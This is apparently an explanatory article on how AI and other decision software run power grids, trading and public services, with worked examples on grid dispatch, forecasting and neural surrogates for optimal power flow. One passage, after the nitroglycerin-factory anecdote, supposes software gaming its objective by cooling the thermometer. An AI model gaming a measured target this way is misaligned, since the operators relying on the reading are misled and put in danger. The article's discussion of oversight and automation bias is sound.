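# AI in the management of power grids, logistics, trading and public policy

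## What it means for software to manage a system

Electricity grids, supply chains, financial markets and government offices depend on software that takes in measurements, computes a response and often carries it out without waiting for human approval. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote. Much of it is older. Automatic controls have long balanced power grids, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, dates from 1947. More recent programs learn by trial and error in simulators, or use a large language model to work through a task in several steps.

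A few engineering concepts describe the software used in jobs as different as operating a power grid and administering public benefits. The oldest of these concepts is the control loop.

### The control loop

A control loop is the repeating cycle in which a system measures, predicts, chooses an action, acts and measures again. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces it with a household thermostat. It is 50°F (10°C) outside, and at 6 a.m. the thermostat's target, or setpoint, rises from 55°F to 65°F (18°C). The sensor, a thermometer, gives a reading below the setpoint. The controller compares the two and opens the gas valve. The furnace, which engineers call the actuator, heats the house faster than the walls lose heat. The controller shuts the furnace off when the temperature is slightly above 65°F, and the cycle starts again when the house cools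 to slightly below 65°F. The heat leaking through the walls is the disturbance. The thermostat holds the temperature steady without measuring the weather, because the weather's effects soon show up in the room temperature.

This works because the controller measures again after each action, and the same chapter gives figures for a car's cruise control. If the controller sets the throttle once and ignores the speedometer, the car loses 5 mph on a 1% slope. If it corrects the throttle from the speedometer reading, the car loses about 0.05 mph. But if the correction is too strong, the feedback loop can amplify its own errors, as a public-address system squeals when the microphone picks up the loudspeakers.

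The simplest thermostat makes no predictions. Some newer ones use a motion detector to learn when people are usually at home, and adjust the setpoint to suit. The chapter counts that as AI, though the underlying control loop, with its valve and furnace, is unchanged. Prediction is also useful in power stations, because demand for electricity follows a familiar daily pattern and a boiler needs time to raise steam.

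On a grid, the sensors measure the frequency of the alternating current, which drops when consumption exceeds generation. The actuators are the power plants, and a typical disturbance is a cloud passing over a solar farm. In a warehouse, the stock record provides the measurement, a purchase order or a robot's movement is the action, and a late ship is a disturbance. A trading program measures prices and the orders waiting on an exchange. It acts by placing or cancelling its own orders, and the disturbances come from everyone else's trading. In a benefits office, the measurements are claim forms and income records, the actions are payments, refusals and demands for repayment, and the disturbances are events such as a lost job or a new baby.

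Any of these loops can fail because of a wrong sensor reading. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against the wall behind the thermostat, and now he freezes in his study whenever dinner is baking on a cold day, even though the furnace and controller work properly. A benefits office has the same problem when its records misstate a claimant's income for that month.

### Four kinds of decision software

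To choose an action, the loop can use fixed rules, mathematical optimisation, a learned policy or a language-model agent. Real systems often combine these methods. For instance, an optimiser may use a trained model's forecast, with fixed rules to check the output.

Fixed rules are instructions such as "if the stock falls below 40 boxes, order 100 more". Someone must be able to state the right thresholds beforehand, but an auditor can read every rule and test the cases on either side of each threshold. Large rule books are harder to audit because rules interact and the number of combinations grows quickly. A program that follows its rules exactly can still fail if a rule is bad or if a case arises that the rule's author didn't foresee.

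Mathematical optimisation replaces the instructions with a description of the goal. An engineer writes down an objective, the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and a set of constraints, the limits that a decision must respect:

maximise f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Here x is the decision, f(x) is the objective and each gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 is one of the m constraints. Suppose x lists the parcels to load on a van and f(x) is their total value. If the van can carry 1,000 kilograms, one constraint is "weight of the load minus 1,000 ≤ 0". A decision is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, so a load of 1,100 kilograms is not feasible, however valuable. A program called a solver then searches for the best feasible decision. *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, describes this approach as "say what you want, not how to get it".

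The method needs a correct model of the system and usually a forecast as well. With these, anyone can check whether the solver's answer is feasible by putting it back into the constraints. Whether the solver can also be relied on to find the best answer depends on whether the problem is convex. In a convex problem, any decision that is better than all similar ones is also the best overall, and solvers find it reliably, sometimes within milliseconds. SpaceX uses such solvers to help land its Falcon 9 rockets. For other problems, Boyd and his co-authors note, the fast methods find a decision that is good compared with similar ones but don't show how much better another might be. Methods that do find the best decision can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. The full calculation of how power flows through a grid is one of these harder problems.

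No solver can check that the objective is what people want. The feedback-control textbook tells of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to "keep that reading below 300°". A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated, and they got out just before the explosion. The textbook uses the story to argue for automatic control, but software told to minimise a reading could do the same thing if it were able to cool the thermometer and no constraint ruled that out.

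A learned policy is a trained rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Many such policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total. The reward often comes late. Charging a battery at noon, for example, costs money immediately and pays off only in the evening. Training therefore takes many attempts, and most of them happen in a simulator because operators would not let an untrained program experiment on a live grid. How well the policy works on the real system then depends on how closely the simulator resembles it.

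A surrogate model is a fast model trained to imitate a slower exact calculation, using thousands of cases that the slower method has already solved. Surrogates show how far engineers can check a trained model in advance. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks to imitate a grid calculation on four benchmark grids, the largest with 793 connection points. On 5,000 test cases per grid, the violations of physical limits were mostly minor. Because test cases can miss a rare but damaging violation, the researchers also used a verification program to compute a ceiling on the worst violation across a continuous range of inputs. The ceilings were higher than any violation found in the test cases. Training against the worst case lowered them, though not always to zero. For one type of network, the ceiling on voltage violations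 at generators was still as high as a tenth of the nominal voltage on some grids. Such a guarantee also covers only the specified range of inputs. The scenarios in this study had loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, and a heatwave can push demand past that.

Another approach is to check each answer as it comes out and repair the bad ones. Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, do this for small generators and batteries on local networks. Their method repeatedly halves the distance between a point that is certain to be feasible and the neural network's faulty answer, to find a feasible decision close to that answer. In their experiments the repair took about a thousandth of a second. The method works because the limits of an electrical network are available as equations.

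Language-model agents rarely have that advantage. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses software tools, such as a browser, a database or an ordering system, to carry out multi-step tasks. It needs instructions in ordinary language, access to the tools and permission to use them. Its developers can test it on sample tasks and enforce hard limits outside the model, such as a spending cap or an account that can read records but not change them. They cannot test it on everything it might read in an email or on a web page, and there is no agreed range of inputs over which to compute a ceiling like the one for the grid surrogates. Test results also go out of date. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates that would state how independently an agent may act. The certificates would have to be renewed whenever the agent gets a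 new tool or moves to a new environment, because either change can alter its behaviour.

### Levels of authority

A program can have one of four levels of authority, regardless of how it reaches its decisions. It may advise without acting, act only after a person approves, act unless a person vetoes, or act alone.

The scale condenses a much older one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to the researchers Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The US Federal Aviation Administration printed a ten-step version in its design standard, *Automation* (2003). At several of the steps, the system gives advice, offering every option, a short list or a single suggestion. At the next step up, it acts if the user approves, and at the one after that, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within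 a limited time. At the top four steps, the system acts first, and the steps differ only in whether and when it tells the user.

Feng and his co-authors argue that how much authority software has is a design choice. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, or let a crude program run unattended. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so calling a product an "agent" does not show how much it can do without approval. Requiring human approval does not guarantee much oversight either. People who approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them, and even attentive people are subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

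The FAA standard advises that where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should do no more than suggest a preferred action. In grid balancing, the stakes are enormous and the system acts alone, but the task is narrow and well understood, and no person could do it fast enough. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, accordingly allows instantaneous physical stabilisation to run without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits, but keeps mandatory approval for high-impact actions.

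Speed largely determines which levels are possible. The technical specification *AGC Frequency Control* describes a grid control computer that sends new settings to generators every two to five seconds. The underlying dispatch, the instruction that tells each power plant how much to produce, changes every five minutes. Stock markets are several orders of magnitude faster. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied races in which several firms try to exploit or withdraw the same outdated price, using exchange messages that include the losers' failed attempts. For shares in London's FTSE 100 index, there was about one race per minute per share, and the most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A blink lasts at least ten thousand times as long. Nobody can approve or veto a single order at that pace, so people approve the program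 and its limits beforehand and can only halt it afterwards.

| Domain | Measurements | Decisions | Typical pace | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Frequency, demand, flows on lines | Output of each plant, switching of lines | Seconds for balancing, minutes for dispatch | Control-room operators, by taking manual control |
| Logistics | Stock, orders, positions of vehicles | How much to order, which route to take | Days for stock and freight, much less inside a warehouse | Planners and warehouse managers |
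| Trading | Prices, waiting orders, the firm's own holdings | Which orders to place or cancel | Microseconds for the fastest firms | The firm, with a kill switch that halts its own programs; the exchange, with a circuit breaker that pauses the whole market |
| Public policy | Tax and income records, claims, economic statistics | Tax rates, benefit rules, individual cases | Months or years for a public policy, far less for a single case | Ministers and legislators for the policy; caseworkers and courts for a case |

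The right to stop a system is useful only if someone can then do its work without it. *Standard BAL-005-0b*, an older rule for North American grids published by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the west of the continent, required operators to adjust generation by hand if the automatic system failed. A trading firm can stop trading, although it may be left holding shares it meant to sell. A benefits office that switches off its software must still pay people on time.

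It is hard to establish how much authority organisations hand over to AI, even in finance, where regulators ask. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the same survey found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those had given the agents autonomy. The 2% and 93% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms. A firm with one unsupervised agent among a hundred supervised tools would count towards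 the 93%. AI adoption also grew rapidly in the two years between the surveys.

### What goes by the name of AI

The label "AI" is a poor guide both to how a system works and to how much authority it has. The program that adjusts generators every few seconds is old and was not trained. According to course notes from Iowa State University, engineers at General Electric under Nathan Cohn developed it, and its basic form is still in use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) notes that railway traffic software has traditionally relied on operations research, a branch of mathematics developed for planning and scheduling. The paper also describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools to reach a grid control room. GridOptions uses an optimisation method to produce several plans for relieving overloaded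 lines, which it offers to operators only as advice.

Even when a system contains a trained model, the model may not be what improves its performance. One popular technique speeds up grid calculations by training a model to predict which constraints will matter, so that the solver can ignore the rest. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026) compared this technique with an older method that uses no learning and keeps only the constraints that define the feasible region. On a fixed network, the trained model had no advantage. The published speed-ups came from giving the solver a smaller problem, which the older method also does. The following sections therefore specify whether each system runs on fixed rules, optimisation, a learned policy or a language-model agent, whatever its vendor calls it.

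## Forecasts and assistants in the electricity control room

A power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so power stations have to generate what customers use at the moment they use it. When demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning turbines and generators. They slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with them. A standard formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

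rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency (60 hertz in North America), ΔP is the shortfall in megawatts (MW) and S is the total capacity of the generators running. H is how many seconds the energy in their spinning parts could supply that full capacity. If S is 50,000 MW, H is 4 seconds and a 1,000 MW power station fails, the frequency starts to fall at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing responded, protective devices would begin cutting customers off within several seconds.

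Automatic controls handle those first seconds, while operators spend most of a shift planning ahead. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), divides the job into three steps: knowing how much demand is coming, scheduling generation to meet it, and choosing the lines that will carry the power. Operators have two main tools. One collects measurements and sends commands to equipment, and the other calculates the present state of the grid and what would happen if a line or power station failed. North America's reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages in 2023, and regional and company manuals bring the total to several thousand. Operators must find the right procedure quickly, agree on a decision with colleagues and record their reasons. AI has entered this work mainly through better forecasts and through assistants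 that search and summarise.

### What a forecast error costs

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators schedule them using a forecast of net load, which is demand minus the expected output of wind and solar. If the forecast is too high, the utility pays for fuel and staff it doesn't need. If it is too low, the utility has to buy power at short notice.

Tami Wilson, finance chief of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, said that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In the utility's joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), she put the cost of one degree on the coldest winter day at up to $100,000 an hour. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an implied price of about $1,000 per megawatt-hour of emergency power.

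Suppose a utility like this expects a net load of 4,000 MW at 7 a.m. in January, but the morning is two degrees colder than forecast and demand is 200 MW higher than planned. If the utility has 150 MW of reserve, meaning spare capacity ready to run, it must buy the other 50 MW, which costs $50,000 for the hour.

Planners can use past forecast errors to choose the size of the reserve. Suppose the demand forecast has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 150 MW, and the wind and solar forecasts have one of 200 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined figure is √(150² + 200²) = 250 MW. Suppose also that each megawatt of reserve costs $20 an hour to keep ready, and each megawatt of shortfall costs $1,000 an hour. An extra megawatt is then worth having as long as the chance of needing it is above 20/1,000, or 2%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance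 falls to 2% at 2.05 standard deviations above the forecast, so the utility should hold about 510 MW.

A better weather model might cut the demand error by a third, from 150 to 100 MW. If the wind and solar errors stayed the same, the combined error would fall to 224 MW and the reserve to about 460 MW, only a tenth less than before.

Grids also keep reserves in case a power station suddenly fails, and the rules for setting the amounts can be cruder than this calculation. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electricity demand, calculates once a year how much reserve it needs. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says the annual figure can sometimes be too low, and suggests that machine learning could forecast how much is needed when the grid is under stress.

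### Forecasting tools in use

ERCOT says it already uses trained forecasts for two narrower purposes. One predicts how much energy is left in the grid's batteries, individually and in total. This matters because a battery holding 50 megawatt-hours can deliver 100 MW for only half an hour. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their demand. Both update every hour and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. They average the results of several trained models, and a separate neural network provides additional forecasts for some extreme weather. Staff consult the results in an analysis tool, so the forecasts are only advisory.

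Santee Cooper is deploying a version of Google's machine-learning weather model, WeatherNext 2, adapted to its territory, where two artificial lakes are large enough to create a microclimate. The model produces hundreds of weather scenarios in under a minute, for up to 15 days ahead. A utility could hold more reserve on days when the scenarios differ widely. Google's Raiford Smith said at a press conference that conventional forecasts, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere, do well for 24 to 48 hours and then lose accuracy quickly. However, Google supplies the competing model, and weather services routinely publish physics-based forecasts for much longer periods.

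The savings at Santee Cooper are still a target, which Smith (2026), in *Resilient, Reliable, Ready*, puts at up to $3 million a year. If a one-degree error costs $100,000 an hour when power is most expensive, the utility would reach that target by avoiding such errors in 30 of those hours.

NextEra Energy, a large US power company, says a tool that helps with dispatch and outage scheduling saved its customers more than $20 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026 (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). NextEra has since launched a software suite called Optos, which includes Optos Composer. According to Smith, Composer coordinates generation, fuel, maintenance, trading, reserves and storage. The $20 million figure is NextEra's own and depends on an estimate of what the same months would have cost without the tool. It also covers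 much more than forecasting, so it can't be used to work out what a better forecast is worth.

### Assistants for alarms and procedures

A single fault on a grid can set off many alarms, and some faulty sensors produce alarms that repeatedly switch on and off. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has built an assistant called aLLarMa that lets operators ask about alarms in ordinary language, for example to see all voltage alarms or a count by hour. It returns a table, a diagram of the equipment and an explanation written by a language model.

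EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents aLLarMa as a public demonstration, with an early version that covers a single substation. According to the slides, the operational data stays separate from the language model and built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", the false details that language models sometimes produce, but the slides include no test results to support this. Keeping the data separate may well protect the table from errors, but the model can still explain it wrongly. This risk matters more now that the tool also gives advice, in the form of basic suggested actions added in a 2026 update.

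In NREL's more ambitious design, eGridGPT, a language model combines an operator's question with live grid data and drafts possible responses. A digital twin, a detailed simulation of the grid, then tests each draft. The software discards any that would cause serious disruption and shows the rest to the operator, who can add complications such as a failed communication link and run the simulation again. The operator makes the final decision, partly because, as Choi and colleagues point out, eGridGPT cannot be held legally accountable.

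In 2024 this was a concept with one preliminary test, on a clerical problem. Equipment often has different names in the grid model used for live operations and the one used for planning, and matching the names by hand takes weeks. A small language model matched them within a minute. When the researchers simulated a grid event with the converted model, the power flows and frequency were very close to those from the operational model. The test supports using language models to match records, but it did not involve advising an operator during an emergency. Later sections cover software that proposes actions on the grid.

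### California's agents for planned outages

Power lines and power stations need maintenance, and taking one out of service reduces the grid's spare capacity. Two outages that are harmless separately can overload another line if they fall on the same day. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) reviews requests to take equipment out of service for much of the western United States, and language-model agents now do part of the checking.

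The fullest account comes from the supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI). *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by OATI executive Khuhro, describes what CAISO presented at an engineering conference in 2026. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Some requests enter the process 90 to 120 days before the outage, and all the details have to be right by the day it begins.

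The platform, called Genie, divides the work among several agents:

- The Workflow Agent runs overnight. It reviews the next day's outages and writes a report that flags anything unusual.
- The Advisor Agent answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, with citations.
- The Recon Agent watches critical outages during the day and alerts staff if changing conditions create a problem.
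- A further group combines these jobs and starts work when an event, or the program that coordinates the agents, triggers it.

Latitude Media described some of the checks in a report on the pilot stage. One agent reads the free-text notes attached to a request, using CAISO's dictionary of operational terms, and flags discrepancies. Another looks for earlier outages with similar equipment, locations and procedures to anticipate risks. OATI tested the agents one at a time so it could trace a wrong answer to the agent that produced it.

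Khuhro says the nightly run analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the decision. OATI calls some of the agents "autonomous", but they only have authority to advise.

The software runs in eight minutes, but much of the 40 hours of human work remains, since people still have to read the reports and decide. OATI told Latitude Media that the first measure of success would be whether total reviewing time fell, and that CAISO was still working out how long reviews took without Genie. Khuhro gives no new total for the analysts' hours and doesn't say how many problems the agents catch or miss. He reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes, and that staff have a new map of spare capacity across the region.

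CAISO's chief executive describes the project more modestly in a letter, *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, calling it a pilot and giving no running time (Mainzer, 2025). Khuhro later described the system as being in daily use. A senior adviser at CAISO, quoted by Latitude Media during the pilot, was cautiously optimistic but said, "I don't want to overhype it".

### How errors get in

Trained forecasts are least reliable in weather unlike their training data, and the coldest mornings, when errors do the most harm, have the fewest past examples. Extreme weather can also upset the reserve calculation. A winter storm may raise demand and stop wind turbines at the same time, so the errors in the demand and wind forecasts add up instead of partly cancelling. In the worked example, the combined error would be 350 MW instead of 250 MW. The chance that the 510 MW reserve is too small would rise from 2%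 to about 7%, even if each forecast were as accurate as before.

Other errors come from the data. ERCOT found that most odd prices in its real-time market came from wrong inputs to the program that calculates dispatch. Its checks use fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a trained detector to find them faster. But a trained model is also vulnerable to bad data, and ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

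Language-model agents also need fresh data. If an agent checks a request against the morning's list of outages, it will miss a line that failed at noon. At the conference, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data can lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures, in which one breakdown overloads the next part of the grid. He also reported that language models invent categories of data and sometimes write a query in the wrong computer language. A database will usually reject such a query, which makes the mistake easier to notice than a fluent but false summary. Anderson proposes giving agents data in a standard format and having them run conventional grid calculations to check a proposed action.

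A missed event is harder still to catch, because the reviewer sees no recommendation to question. If the nightly report flags 20 of 500 requests, a reviewer who trusts it may only skim the other 480 and miss a dangerous combination among them. When asked about this, the panel in Khuhro's account recommended comparing the agents with older methods, testing them separately in each region and keeping people as a second line of defence. The comparison would show how often the agents miss something, but the human check is less dependable because automation bias is strongest where a tool is usually right.

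Even so, guidance for the industry relies on that human check. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, took the position in a November 2024 white paper that the operator has the final say. Its more recent work on AI concerns the AI industry's demand for electricity. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes voluntary guidance that a NERC working group issued in May 2026 on data centres and other large customers, whose consumption can drop suddenly or oscillate. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published principles for adding AI to industrial control systems. Wills's *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* lists the first two as understanding the AI and considering its use. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has gone further and audited its utilities' use of AI, citing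 a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

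## Calculating how much each power plant should produce

Once a grid operator has a forecast of demand, it has to decide how much each power plant will produce. Engineers call this calculation optimal power flow. It has an objective, which is to make the total cost of generation as small as possible, and four main kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: at every bus (a point where lines, plants or customers connect), generation minus demand equals the power leaving along the lines.
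- Plant limits: each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- Line limits: no line carries more than it can without overheating.
- Voltage limits: the voltage at every bus stays within a set band, for example within 10% of its normal value.

An exact solver can take minutes on a large grid. A surrogate model takes a fraction of a second, but its answer can be very close to the right one and still break a constraint.

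### A grid with two plants

Suppose customers at B need 150 MW. A plant at A generates for $20 per megawatt-hour and a plant at B for $50, and each can produce up to 200 MW. The line from A to B carries at most 100 MW. If a and b are the two plants' outputs, the problem is:

minimise 20a + 50b subject to a + b = 150, 0 ≤ a ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 200

The limit on a is 100, not 200, because everything the plant at A produces has to cross the line. Each megawatt shifted from B to A saves $30 an hour, so A should produce as much as the line can carry. The right answer is 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, at a cost of $4,500 an hour.

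Now suppose a surrogate outputs 103 MW and 47 MW. This meets demand and seems to cost $4,410, but the $90 saving comes only from overloading the line by 3 MW. The line may withstand that for a while, but it can also overheat and sag into a tree, or protective equipment can disconnect it.

Researchers often score surrogates by the cost gap, which is how far the surrogate's cost is from the exact solver's, in either direction. Here the gap is 2%. An answer of 97 and 53 would respect every limit, but it would cost $4,590 and have the same gap, so the cost gap doesn't distinguish the safe answer from the unsafe one.

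### Why alternating current makes it hard

On a real grid, the voltage at each bus is a wave with a height, V, and a timing, the phase angle θ. Power flows from a bus whose wave is ahead to one whose wave is behind. For a line without losses, the standard formula is:

flow from A to B = V_A × V_B × sin(θ_A − θ_B) / X

Here X is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The products and sines make the problem non-convex, so a fast solver may miss the best decision. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The feasible decisions can also form separate regions, with only infeasible decisions between them.

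Small changes in conditions can also slow a solver down. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard solver took 24 seconds on a model of the Texas grid at normal load, and 83 seconds when the load rose by less than 10%. *CANOS* (Piloto, Liguori and colleagues, 2024) reports a solve time of over 14 minutes on a 10,000-bus grid, which is too long when dispatch changes every five minutes. The researchers used free software with default settings and expected better components to shorten that time.

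Operators therefore rely on a simplified, linear version. It sets every voltage to its normal value, ignores losses and replaces the sine with the angle, so the flow becomes (θ_A − θ_B) / X. Engineers call this DC optimal power flow because the equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit, though the grid still runs on alternating current (AC). At an angle of 10 degrees, replacing the sine causes an error of 0.5%. But if the voltage at both ends is 5% low, the line delivers about 10% less power than the linear formula gives.

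The linear version also leaves out reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without delivering energy to customers. Reactive power helps maintain voltage, but it uses some of the lines' capacity. The full line limit is p² + q² ≤ S², where p is ordinary (active) power, q is reactive power and S is the line's capacity. If the line from A to B has a capacity of 100 and carries 44 units of reactive power, it can carry only about 90 MW of active power. The cheapest feasible dispatch then costs $4,800 an hour instead of $4,500.

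Microsoft found that on its models of US grids, the full AC solution cost a median of 1.8% more than the linear one, and up to 13.8% more. The linear solution can be cheaper because it ignores some constraints. Piloto's team calculated what would happen if a 500-bus grid used the linear solution. The plant left free to absorb any remaining imbalance ended up outside its limits by an average of 403 MW, more than a third of its maximum output of 1,164 MW.

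### Planning for the loss of any one component

Operators also have to keep the grid safe if any single line, transformer or plant fails, a rule known as N-1. Suppose two circuits connect A to B, and each can carry up to 50 MW. If one fails, all of the power from A shifts to the other. A can therefore send only 50 MW if the grid is to stay safe without further action, so B has to produce 100 MW and the cost rises to $6,000 an hour. The extra $1,500 pays for protection against a failure that will probably not happen in that hour. Operators can spend less if a circuit can tolerate a short overload while the plant at B increases its output.

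The 10,000-bus grid in Piloto's tests has more than 15,000 lines, transformers and generators, and each possible failure adds its own constraints. IBM Research's *From vision to reality* says that MISO, which runs the grid in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes. At that volume, even a one-second calculation is slow, which is much of the reason surrogates are appealing.

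### How engineers train a surrogate

A surrogate learns from solved cases, so engineers first run an exact solver on many combinations of demand and equipment. *JuMP powers foundational models for the electric grid* (Dowson, 2026) reports that Microsoft solved hundreds of thousands of cases on more than 150 network layouts for its surrogate GridSFM. Engineers still run the slow calculations, but they do most of them before the surrogate goes into use.

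Piloto and his co-authors prepared 300,000 examples for each version of each grid by varying every customer's demand independently by up to 20%. In one version, they also removed a line, transformer or generator from half the examples. They used a graph neural network, which represents buses as nodes and lines as links, and passes information between neighbouring nodes for 36 to 60 rounds. Because the model takes the grid's layout as an input, the same model can give an answer after a line has failed.

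The training examples matter as much as the neural network. Demand tends to rise and fall together across a region, a pattern missing from examples that vary each location's demand independently. Many data sets also keep each plant's fuel cost fixed, so a network can memorise which plants usually run at full output. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate from IBM Research and its partners whose training examples vary these costs and scale demand with real hourly profiles. Detailed maps of real grids are often confidential, but *Two collaborative efforts with Microsoft Research* (2026) describes approximate US grid models built from public sources such as OpenStreetMap, the largest with 21,697 buses.

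Even with good examples, errors do the most damage at the limits, because the cheapest decisions usually lie there. In the two-plant example, the right answer uses the line's full 100 MW, so any upward error overloads it. If errors were equally likely in either direction, half the surrogate's answers would overload the line. With ten such limits and independent errors, only about one answer in a thousand would stay within all of them. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it penalises answers of 97 MW and 103 MW equally, as both are 3 MW off.

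Feasible decisions form separate islands, and a small rise in demand can move the best decision from one island to another. A neural network's output changes continuously, so it passes through the infeasible gap between them. Bhan's team trains the network on a relaxed problem that allows constraint violations but penalizes them, which joins the islands. The network's answers may then need repair before anyone can use them.

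### What the surrogates achieve

Google DeepMind's CANOS, the surrogate in Piloto's 2024 paper, showed that the approach could work on large grids. On grids of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 buses, it produced solutions in 33 to 65 milliseconds, with an average cost within 1% of the exact solver's. Its final layer always keeps each plant's output and each voltage within the allowed range. CANOS doesn't guarantee power balance or compliance with line limits, which depend on many outputs at once. On the largest grid, the average imbalance was between 2 and 3 MW per bus.

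A conventional power-flow calculation can remove that imbalance by recomputing the voltages. On the 10,000-bus grid, this step raised the total time from less than a tenth of a second to about 19 seconds. That was still about 46 times faster than the exact solver, but the plant that absorbed the remaining imbalance was outside its limits by about 40 MW on average.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that designs algorithms, to improve a graph neural network for the AC problem (*AlphaEvolve*, 2026). DeepMind reports that the share of cases in which the network found a feasible solution rose from 14% to over 88%. It doesn't give the grid size, the cost error or how small a violation must be for a solution to count as feasible. A grid that updates its dispatch every five minutes needs 288 solutions a day, so a 12% failure rate would leave about 35 in need of repair.

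Microsoft's *GridSFM* describes a single model of the same name for many grids, with an open version for grids of up to a few thousand buses and a larger one for grids of tens of thousands. Microsoft's *GridFM* reports an average cost error of 3.35% for the open version across 54 grids. On a 6,470-bus grid that was not in its training data, the error was about 14%, and it fell to 1.12% after further training on 1,000 solved cases from that grid.

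An outside test shows how little those cost figures reveal about feasibility. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, ran the open version on 500 scenarios for each of two artificial grids, one modelled on Texas (2,000 buses) and one on South Carolina (500 buses). They also gave it extra training on solved cases from each grid. The results for Texas were:

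| Extra training cases | Median cost gap | Cases with an overloaded line | Worst imbalance at any bus (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36% | 100% | 648 MW |
| 10 | 0.87% | 99.8% | 164 MW |
| 100 | 0.44% | 24.1% | 89 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.36% | 17.9% | 56 MW |

The model with the smallest cost gap overloaded lines more often than the one trained on 1,000 cases. The researchers attribute the uneven trend in the cost gap to having selected the models differently. On the South Carolina grid, every version overloaded at least one line in every case. With 1,000 training cases, the cost gap there was only 1.08%, but the median answer overloaded 32 lines.

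GridSFM also estimates whether a scenario has any feasible solution, and Microsoft reports 95.3% balanced accuracy for this. In the outside test, the model without extra training flagged all 500 South Carolina scenarios as infeasible and none of the Texas ones. The exact solver had failed on only 12 of the South Carolina scenarios and 2 of the Texas ones. That is too few to estimate accuracy precisely, but a warning that gives the same result for every scenario on a grid doesn't help an operator tell which ones are infeasible.

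GENCO, the GridFM project's surrogate, repeatedly computes the imbalance at every bus and uses it to correct its next answer. These corrections don't account for line limits. Puech and colleagues report that GENCO solves the optimal power flow problem up to 81 times as fast as an exact solver, and IBM reports a cost gap of 0.3% or less. GENCO handles grids of up to 10,000 buses. Its developers also tested it on a year of records from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, whose network they simplified to about 1,200 buses.

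Speed claims in this field need careful reading. Puech's team points out that many studies run the neural network on a highly parallel graphics processor but the conventional solver on a single processor core. Some also leave out the time needed to prepare the data.

### Repairing an infeasible answer

The cheapest repair happens during training. Engineers add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

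loss = distance from the solver's answer + C × total violation

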